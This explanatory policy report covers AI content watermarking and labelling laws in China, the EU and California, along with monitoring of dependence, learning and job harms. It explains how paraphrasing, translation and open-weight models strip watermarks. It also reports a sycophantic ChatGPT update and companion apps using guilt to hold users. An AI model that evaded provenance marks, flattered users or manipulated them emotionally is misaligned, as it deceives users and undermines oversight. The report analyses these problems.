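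Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because each replacement word is green only by chance and also changes the lists for the word after it. Suppose someone replaces half of the 200 tokens at random. Only about a quarter of the tokens then keep both their original wording and their original predecessor. The expected number of green tokens drops from 130 to between 107 and 108, and z drops to about 1.1, a score that one in seven unmarked texts would reach. Translating the text with a tool that adds no watermark replaces every word, so none of the pattern remains.

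Computer code and factual passages are hard to watermark because they leave the model few choices about which word comes next, and so little room for a pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia".

Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would do, it uses the key and the preceding words to choose between them, instead of an ordinary random number. It has no fixed preference for green words, so the formula above doesn't apply directly, but the detector also checks whether the words match the key more often than chance would explain. In DeepMind's trial on live traffic, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

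A positive result shows that Claude processed a text, but doesn't prove that Claude wrote it. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the essay carries a full watermark. A teacher who treats the result as proof of cheating would punish the student for their own work. A negative result is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, short passages and unsupported settings among the reasons a mark may be missing. People can also remove the mark deliberately, and CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has released a tool that he says does this.

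Most ordinary readers cannot run the detection test themselves. Anthropic gives regulators, media, researchers and similar organisations access to its text detector. Caution is reasonable because anyone with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Other companies have done less to mark text. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio.

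Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken watermarking as a way to identify AI-generated content. The software that runs the model usually adds the watermark, so a user who controls that software can skip this step. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could do this by deleting a line of code. Developers can train a watermark into the model itself, but further training may remove it. People intent on deception will move to unmarked models, so marked content will increasingly come from people with no intent to deceive.

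### Rules in China, the EU and California

All three jurisdictions require companies that offer AI generators to mark what they produce. They differ mainly over what happens to the mark afterwards.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offering the generator | Visible label where content could mislead the public; hidden label in the metadata | Machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it, for text, images, audio and video | Hidden mark in images, video and audio; option of a visible label; free detector |
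| Platform showing the content | Check the metadata and label the content | No duty under the AI Act | From January 2027, large platforms must show provenance information |
| Deployer or private user | Declare AI content when posting it | Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts; private users are exempt | No general duty to label |

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. They require the hidden label in a file's metadata to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must label posts according to the strength of the evidence. They label a picture as AI-generated if the metadata shows that AI made it, as possibly AI-generated if the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the only evidence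 is traces of AI that the platform detects. App stores must check the labelling materials of generative AI apps before listing the apps.

The measures also ban maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so. A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. These logs help investigators trace fraudsters but could equally help the authorities trace anonymous satirists, particularly as the reference number stays in the file. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise against processing information about a content's creator for marking purposes.

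The EU's marking duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. During the summer, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave generators on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. But 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that common EU technical standards were still being drafted.

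The EU AI Act separately requires deployers to disclose when content is a deepfake, which it defines as realistic AI images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For example, a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

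The EU scheme has a large gap, because viewers might see no label on a deepfake even if everyone complies. Suppose a private individual makes a fake video of the local mayor taking a bribe and posts it on social media. The company behind the generator must embed a mark. The individual has no duty to label the video under Article 50, because the Commission counts deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as non-professional use. The platform has no duty under the Act either, and the Commission only "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks. Other EU law partly fills the gap by requiring the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation. China's direct duty on platforms is the better design here, although the Indicator audits did not test how well it works inside China.

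Article 50 of the EU AI Act also covers open-source generators. But the marking duty applies to complete AI systems, and the Commission merely encourages developers who release a model on its own to build in marking. Someone who downloads the model and writes a private tool around it can produce unmarked pictures without any company breaking the rule.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to mark AI-generated content. According to IPTC (2026), signatories promise to combine signed metadata with watermarks, keep existing marks in material that users upload, and forbid users from removing marks. They must also offer a free means of detection. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed one or both of the code's sections, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney and xAI, the maker of Grok, are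 not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 50 and show by other means that their marks are adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as Article 50. It covers providers with more than a million monthly users and leaves out text. Both laws require a way for people to check the origin of content, but early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies, run with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image made by its own tool.

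Even a perfect detector of this kind recognises only one company's marks, so a journalist with a suspicious picture has to try the detectors one after another. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by routing queries between detectors or by adding a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points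 on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels didn't significantly change how far people's opinions moved. This is reasonable in one respect, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Labels have a different effect on news headlines, perhaps because readers have to rely on the source. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved, so a newspaper that used AI for a first draft could lose trust it deserved.

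People can find a video hard to discount even after being warned that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The three experiments each had fewer than 300 participants, and judging a stranger in a survey has no consequences, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that a label may not repair the damage to victims of impersonation, even if everyone reads and believes it.

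Incomplete labelling could also lead people to take the absence of a label as a sign of authenticity. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. The effect may be weaker for AI labels, which are not fact-checks, but it is still worrying when the best platforms miss a third of marked content.

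People may also dismiss real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so video may now offer less protection against such false claims.

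### Fraud, impersonation and honest persuasion

Marking should help most against people who use mainstream AI tools and make little effort to hide it. For example, a platform that checks for marks could automatically hold back an advertisement in which a marked video shows a famous investor recommending a share. It could screen millions of advertisements this way without anyone judging whether a face looks real. The same check would slow down accounts that mass-produce fake news footage.

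Marking AI-generated content will help much less against a skilled fraudster, who can choose a model that doesn't mark its output. A parent who hears a cloned voice begging for money on the phone is also unlikely to have a detector available. Hanging up and calling the child's number is a far better defence.

For institutions that fear impersonation, signing genuine content may be more useful than marking fakes. A bank or news agency can attach its own C2PA signature to every video it publishes, and a forger cannot produce that signature with any AI tool. This works only if platforms display signatures and viewers learn to expect them. It also puts honest witnesses at a disadvantage, because a real video of police violence from a cheap phone would have no signature and might look suspicious as a result.

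Marking AI-generated content does not prevent harms that don't depend on deception. A sexualised deepfake of the kind Grok produced humiliates the woman in it even if it is labelled. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that an AI-written political message can change votes even when it is openly labelled. A campaign could send a million voters individually tailored messages, label every one correctly and comply with Article 50. A society that wants to limit this will need rules on political advertising and the use of personal data.

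## Controls for harms that show only across many users: jobs, dependence and learning

Screening and marking deal with one message, picture or video at a time, so they miss harms that no single output causes, such as emotional dependence, the loss of entry-level jobs and lost learning. A worked homework answer is harmless on its own, but a pupil who never solves a problem unaided may learn little. These harms can be detected only by measuring a whole group of people over time.

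### How monitoring works, and how it can mislead

To monitor these harms, a company or government repeats five steps: it chooses an indicator, measures its normal level (the baseline), decides how large a change will prompt action (the trigger), acts when the change reaches that size, and then measures again.

In a hypothetical example, the maker of a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, worries about dependence, so it tracks the share of users who chat for more than three hours a day. The share is 2 per cent in spring, and the company has decided to act if it reaches 3 per cent. In July it reaches 3.2 per cent. The company suspects the chatbot's unprompted "I miss you" messages are the cause and switches them off. By September the share is down to 2.1 per cent.

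The start of school in September may also explain some or all of the fall. The company could have measured the effect of the change by switching off the messages for only a random half of its users. If the share then fell to 2.1 per cent in that half and 2.6 per cent in the other, the change would account for 0.5 points of the fall, and the other 0.6 would have happened anyway.

A government cannot randomly deny AI to half the country's employers, so it has to compare groups that also differ in other ways. This is the loop's main weakness, and it affects each harm differently.

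| Harm | Possible indicator | Possible action | What else could move the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Very long daily use; loneliness in surveys | Change the product's design | School holidays, fewer places to meet |
| Lost learning | Exam results without AI | Replace chatbots that give answers with tutors | Teacher shortages, phones, a new curriculum |
| Lost entry-level jobs | Hiring of under-25s in exposed occupations | Subsidise trainee posts | Interest rates, taxes, fewer young people |

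A badly chosen indicator can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), trials with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the new version, while some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Flattery pleases people, so a company that measures only satisfaction will tend to get more flattery.

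Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is milder where an action is easy to reverse. A company can drop a useless reminder within a week, but an industry that has stopped training beginners may need years to start again.

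Resource use is the easiest of these harms to monitor, because electricity and water are metered. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projects that this will more than double by 2030. The energy used per output is a poor guide to this total. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot took 0.24 watt-hours, so a billion prompts a day would need only about 10 megawatts, far less than one large data centre draws. Data centres also use electricity for training, video and ordinary computing, among other things, and their meters do not separate these uses. The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year. These reports provide an indicator and a baseline, but the rule sets no level of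 use above which anyone must cut back.

### Chatbots and loneliness: a survey and a trial

In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. But about 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is evidence against the idea that this generation has replaced people with chatbots.

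Gallup's researchers warned that their data cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out AI companions. The second explanation alone could produce a higher rate of loneliness among users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely and that companions have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely teenagers and a quarter of the others try one, 100 of the 300 users will be lonely, or 33 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the 700 non-users. A regulator who looked only at those two percentages could wrongly conclude that companions were causing serious harm.

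*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

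On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This result has the same weakness as the Gallup survey, because participants chose how long to chat. A bad month may have led some people to talk to ChatGPT more.

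The comparison between voice and text is more reliable, though it also has a flaw. Among people with equal daily use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. The differences were small, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and they faded with heavy use. But the engaging voice increased daily use from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 minutes. People who type for six minutes a day may therefore differ from people who talk for six, and comparing them loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

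The results still count against some simple design rules, such as avoiding warmer voices to limit dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, found that people who began with high dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics users chose freely.

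These results are weak evidence about the users people worry about most. The average participant was 40 years old and chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Most participants had never used a companion app. A trial that asked heavy teenage users to cut down, in random order, would be far more informative.

### Break reminders, age checks and crisis protocols

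California has regulated companion chatbots without waiting for such a trial. Its law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including referring them to a crisis line. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

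Reminders are easy to add and need no personal data beyond the user's age. But nobody in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged even half an hour a day, so participants would hardly ever have seen a reminder that appears after three hours. When TikTok prompted teenagers after 60 minutes, their use fell only from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. The wording may also be risky. *Reminders that Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that telling an isolated person their confidant isn't real could deepen their distress. The paper presents this as a concern for researchers to test, and it seems a good reason to try different wordings before making one compulsory.

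Who gets the protection depends on age checks. SB 243's protection for minors depends on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. A company can ask for an identity document, which is accurate but puts sensitive data at risk and excludes adults who have none, or it can estimate age from a face or from behaviour. If a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software spots 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for children, it will miss 100,000 minors and restrict 450,000 adults. This is tolerable if the restricted adults only get a milder chatbot and can easily prove their age.

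A company can also exclude minors. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. A month earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a total ban. Exclusion prevents harm on the service that adopts it, but some teenagers will move to a service with weaker safeguards.

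Crisis protocols address the most serious cases, which are common in absolute terms. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to 1.2 million people a week. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such figures could serve as a baseline if companies published them regularly and counted the same way each time.

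California's SB 243 will require operators to report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. The number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in crisis, that the software detects them better, or that the service has grown. Reporting referrals per million users, along with the results of a fixed test of the detection software, would help. Even then, the state would not learn how many people called the helpline after seeing its number.

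### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates the design of human-like AI services as well as the warnings around them. It adopted interim measures on these services on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The measures took effect on 15 July and make providers liable for non-compliance, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists the economic planning commission and the industry ministry among the five departments behind the measures, so they are not the work of the internet regulator alone.

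China's draft rules of December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence. They also required providers to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a shift in Chinese AI policy from controlling content towards addressing a wider range of social risks. It added that much would depend on whether the rules covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots.

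Under the final measures, providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The second assessment is close to a trigger, which is sensible for harms that grow with scale. But it depends only on the number of users, so a service whose users become steadily more dependent won't face it any sooner. The measures have applied for less than five months, too short a time to judge their effect.

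A ban on designing for dependence could be enforced at least against techniques that are easy to recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics prompted up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral farewell. An inspector could test for these tactics in an afternoon with a few hundred goodbyes, and would not need to prove that anyone had become lonelier.

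### The EU's yearly risk cycle

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes part of the monitoring loop a legal duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, take reasonable and effective measures against them, and undergo an independent audit. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to affect them, which is the duty at issue in the EU's Grok case. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the platform must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document how it did so. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

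*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how the DSA lists categories of systemic risk rather than giving a single definition. The categories include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being. Emotional dependence fits under well-being, but lost jobs have no obvious place on the list.

One AI chatbot, ChatGPT, is now subject to these duties. The EU designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In its fuller announcement, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1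 million people in the EU use its search feature and that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat.

It is unclear whether OpenAI must also assess the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" of the search engine. If chat counts as one, OpenAI will have to examine emotional dependence, and approved outside researchers will be able to request data to check its conclusions. A companion app that never searches the web would probably not have these duties, however many users it had, because an app for private conversations with a bot is neither a search engine nor a platform that spreads users' content to the public.

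Social media companies have completed three rounds of these assessments, with limited results. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, reviewed the reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that each report ran to more than 100 pages but did not explain what level of risk the company considered acceptable or how it had measured severity and likelihood. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing how it reached that rating. The companies reported the actions in the loop but left out the trigger and the second measurement.

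Controls on compulsive use have the same gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, observed that YouTube lists its time-management tools in its assessment but does not state whether they reduce the risk of addiction, particularly among minors. YouTube could find out with a randomised comparison, which technology companies routinely use to choose design details such as button colours.

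ECNL goes too far when it contrasts TikTok's claim of more than 98 per cent accuracy in automated moderation with the 43 per cent of complaints that led TikTok to restore content. Both figures can be true, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong. If TikTok removed 100 million items with 98 per cent accuracy, two million removals would be mistaken, enough to account for the 1.3 million items it restored. ECNL is still right that a company should explain such a contrast in its own report.

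Regulators have been cautious about saying what works. The European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators that oversees the DSA with the Commission, mentions concerns about chatbots and minors' mental well-being in its second yearly report (2026). The Board describes many countermeasures, such as switching off infinite scrolling by default, but declines to call any of them best or even good practice. Enforcement may produce clearer answers. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Here the Commission was judging whether a measure works, which companies had mostly avoided doing in their own reports.

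### Learning with an ordinary chatbot and with a tutor

Direct evidence shows that changing an AI product can reduce its harm to learning. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then sat an exam without any aids. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor's instructions contained the correct solution and typical mistakes for each problem, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

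| Practised with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. They did better while they had it but worse once it was gone, and they did not notice that they had learned less. A school or software company that monitored homework scores would have reported a success, so the right indicator is how pupils perform without the tool.

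The tutor removed most of the harm, but pupils learned no more with it than they would have from their notes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for safeguards but weak evidence for buying the product. It covered only four sessions at one school, and the model got only about half of the problems right. Today's models rarely fail at school mathematics, which reduces the harm from wrong explanations but makes copying even more tempting.

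Results can be better when a teacher leads. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided pupils through English exercises with a chatbot. Participants gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a final test, a large effect for such a short programme. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more teaching.

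Pupils can avoid using an AI tutor that has safeguards. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks questions before it explains, but pupils can switch it off. Schools can choose the software used in classrooms but not on pupils' phones. This makes supervised exams more valuable, because they give pupils a reason to practise properly and their results are a measure of learning that AI cannot inflate. An education ministry could introduce a tutor in randomly chosen schools first and compare their exam results with those of schools still waiting for it. Adults can lose skills in a similar way, including the professionals whose job is to check AI's work.

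### Notice, consultation and dismissal

Employment is the hardest case, because researchers cannot yet agree on how large the effect is. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. They compared workers within the same firms, so the fall cannot be explained by those firms doing badly, but it could still reflect other things that hit young programmers at the time, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. The two results are compatible, since a loss concentrated among beginners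 may not show in an average over all workers. Both studies describe a period when AI was much less capable than it is now.

Under existing law, American employers with at least 100 staff must generally announce mass layoffs 60 days ahead, and EU employers must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. Cederlöf, Fredriksson, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, found that Swedish workers with a right to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, though they were less productive while they worked out their notice. But these legal duties apply only to dismissals, so they don't help school-leavers whom nobody hires.

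Consultation can start earlier, when a company introduces the software. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun a pilot before its works council had finished giving its opinion. A French works council can delay a tool but cannot veto it. Staff often know which parts of a job the software can't do, and hearing from them early can prevent expensive mistakes. Employers object that the procedure is slow and that they may have bought newer versions of the software by the time it ends.

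Several American proposals would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025. According to press reports, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box for automation. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled posts is an improvement, but the bill still relies on employers to identify the cause, and they have reasons to misstate it. A company that fears bad publicity will blame the economy, while one that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. It would be better to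 collect facts that are harder to misstate, such as headcount by age and occupation and the AI tools in use, and let statisticians work out the cause.

Some courts and arbitrators have gone further and restricted the dismissals themselves. In 2019, a labour court in Las Palmas ruled that a Spanish company had unfairly dismissed an administrator whose work it had given to a software bot. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances. In an arbitration case that Beijing published in December 2025, a map-data worker's department had closed after the company switched to AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change. A Hangzhou court took a similar view in 2026 of a company that dismissed a quality supervisor after he refused a move that would have cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan.

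Such rulings make the company that gains from automation bear some of the cost, and they push it to offer retraining or a comparable job before dismissing a worker. They don't forbid automation, and in practice the worker usually receives compensation. The argument against them is that employers will hesitate to hire people who are expensive to dismiss. If so, the rulings would protect the supervisor but harm the school-leaver, who is already more exposed.

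### Retraining and income support

Retraining has a mixed record. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Programmes that train people for a particular industry, screen applicants and work closely with employers do better. Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, report that such programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent in randomised trials. But these programmes are small and selective, and nobody knows whether they would work for millions of people at once. AI also makes it harder to choose which occupations to train people for, since it may be able to do the new job before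 they finish training.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if they accept a new job at lower pay. An American scheme for people over 50 covered half the gap for two years, up to $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Wage insurance has perhaps the best evidence of all the employment measures here, and officials need not prove that AI caused the job loss, but it helps only workers who can find another job.

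A guaranteed income would help people even if there were no jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, a modest reduction, although critics point out that it offset part of the benefit. The trial cannot show what would happen if everyone received the money, or if jobs were scarce. At $12,000 a year for each of about 265 million American adults, a universal version would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. Governments might afford that if AI made the economy much richer and they could tax the gains. The payments would still not give young people the experience that comes with a first job.

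## How legal duties are divided between developers and deployers

Wage insurance and a guaranteed income place no duties on the companies that build or use AI. When a harm results from a particular decision, such as rejecting a job application, the law can require those companies to prevent it, but lawmakers must decide which company does what. This is difficult because no company has all the relevant information. In the earlier example of the CV-screening tool, the AI laboratory and the software company know how they built and tested it, but not how a particular supermarket treats applicants who score 59. The supermarket knows that but cannot inspect the model.

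### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see who is involved. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but little beyond that. The supermarket knows the software company and may know which laboratory's model that company rents, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data. The laboratory sees only text arriving from the software company's account.

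This undermines the risk assessments that many AI laws rely on. Assessing the CV tool properly requires knowing both how the model was trained and how employers use the scores. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company knows or controls enough of both. Even a good assessment can go out of date when the laboratory updates the model.

A newer version of the problem involves system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add a prompt but can see only its own. Suppose the laboratory instructs the model to point out unexplained gaps in documents, and the software company instructs it to reward continuous experience. An applicant might then lose points twice for a career break, and nobody who read only one of the prompts would notice.

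*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may never hear of a risk: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier doesn't know about it, or it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Requiring companies to share what they know helps only with the first, and someone has to test the complete system to find the other risks.

According to Cobbe and colleagues, large AI providers offer smaller customers standard terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service and let the provider change or withdraw it. A small software company has little chance of negotiating better terms because it depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on any one customer. Regulators also know too little about who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on these business relationships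 as relatively underdeveloped.

### The EU AI Act and the CV tool

The EU AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk systems and gives each of the three companies a role with its own duties.

| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do |
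| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check data for bias; test accuracy; write instructions; assess and register the system before sale; monitor it afterwards |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the tool; watch for problems and report them; inform applicants |

The software company has the most duties because it is responsible for the whole system, even though it rents the model. Its instructions must state what the tool is for, how accurate it is, and any known circumstances in which it may put people's rights at risk. For hiring tools, the company checks its own compliance without an outside inspector.

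Article 26 sets out the supermarket's duties, which concern how it uses the tool. If the instructions warn that scores are unreliable for people with foreign qualifications and the supermarket still rejects those people automatically, it breaks the rules, however well the software company did its work. The supermarket must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the tool creates a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the software company and the authorities and stop using the tool. It must also keep logs and assign oversight to people with training and real authority.

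The software company is therefore supposed to warn the supermarket of problems, and the supermarket is supposed to report what it observes. But the supermarket can report only what it notices, and it would miss a gap of three applicants. The Act's best remedy is the software company's duty to monitor the tool after sale, since that company can combine its customers' results.

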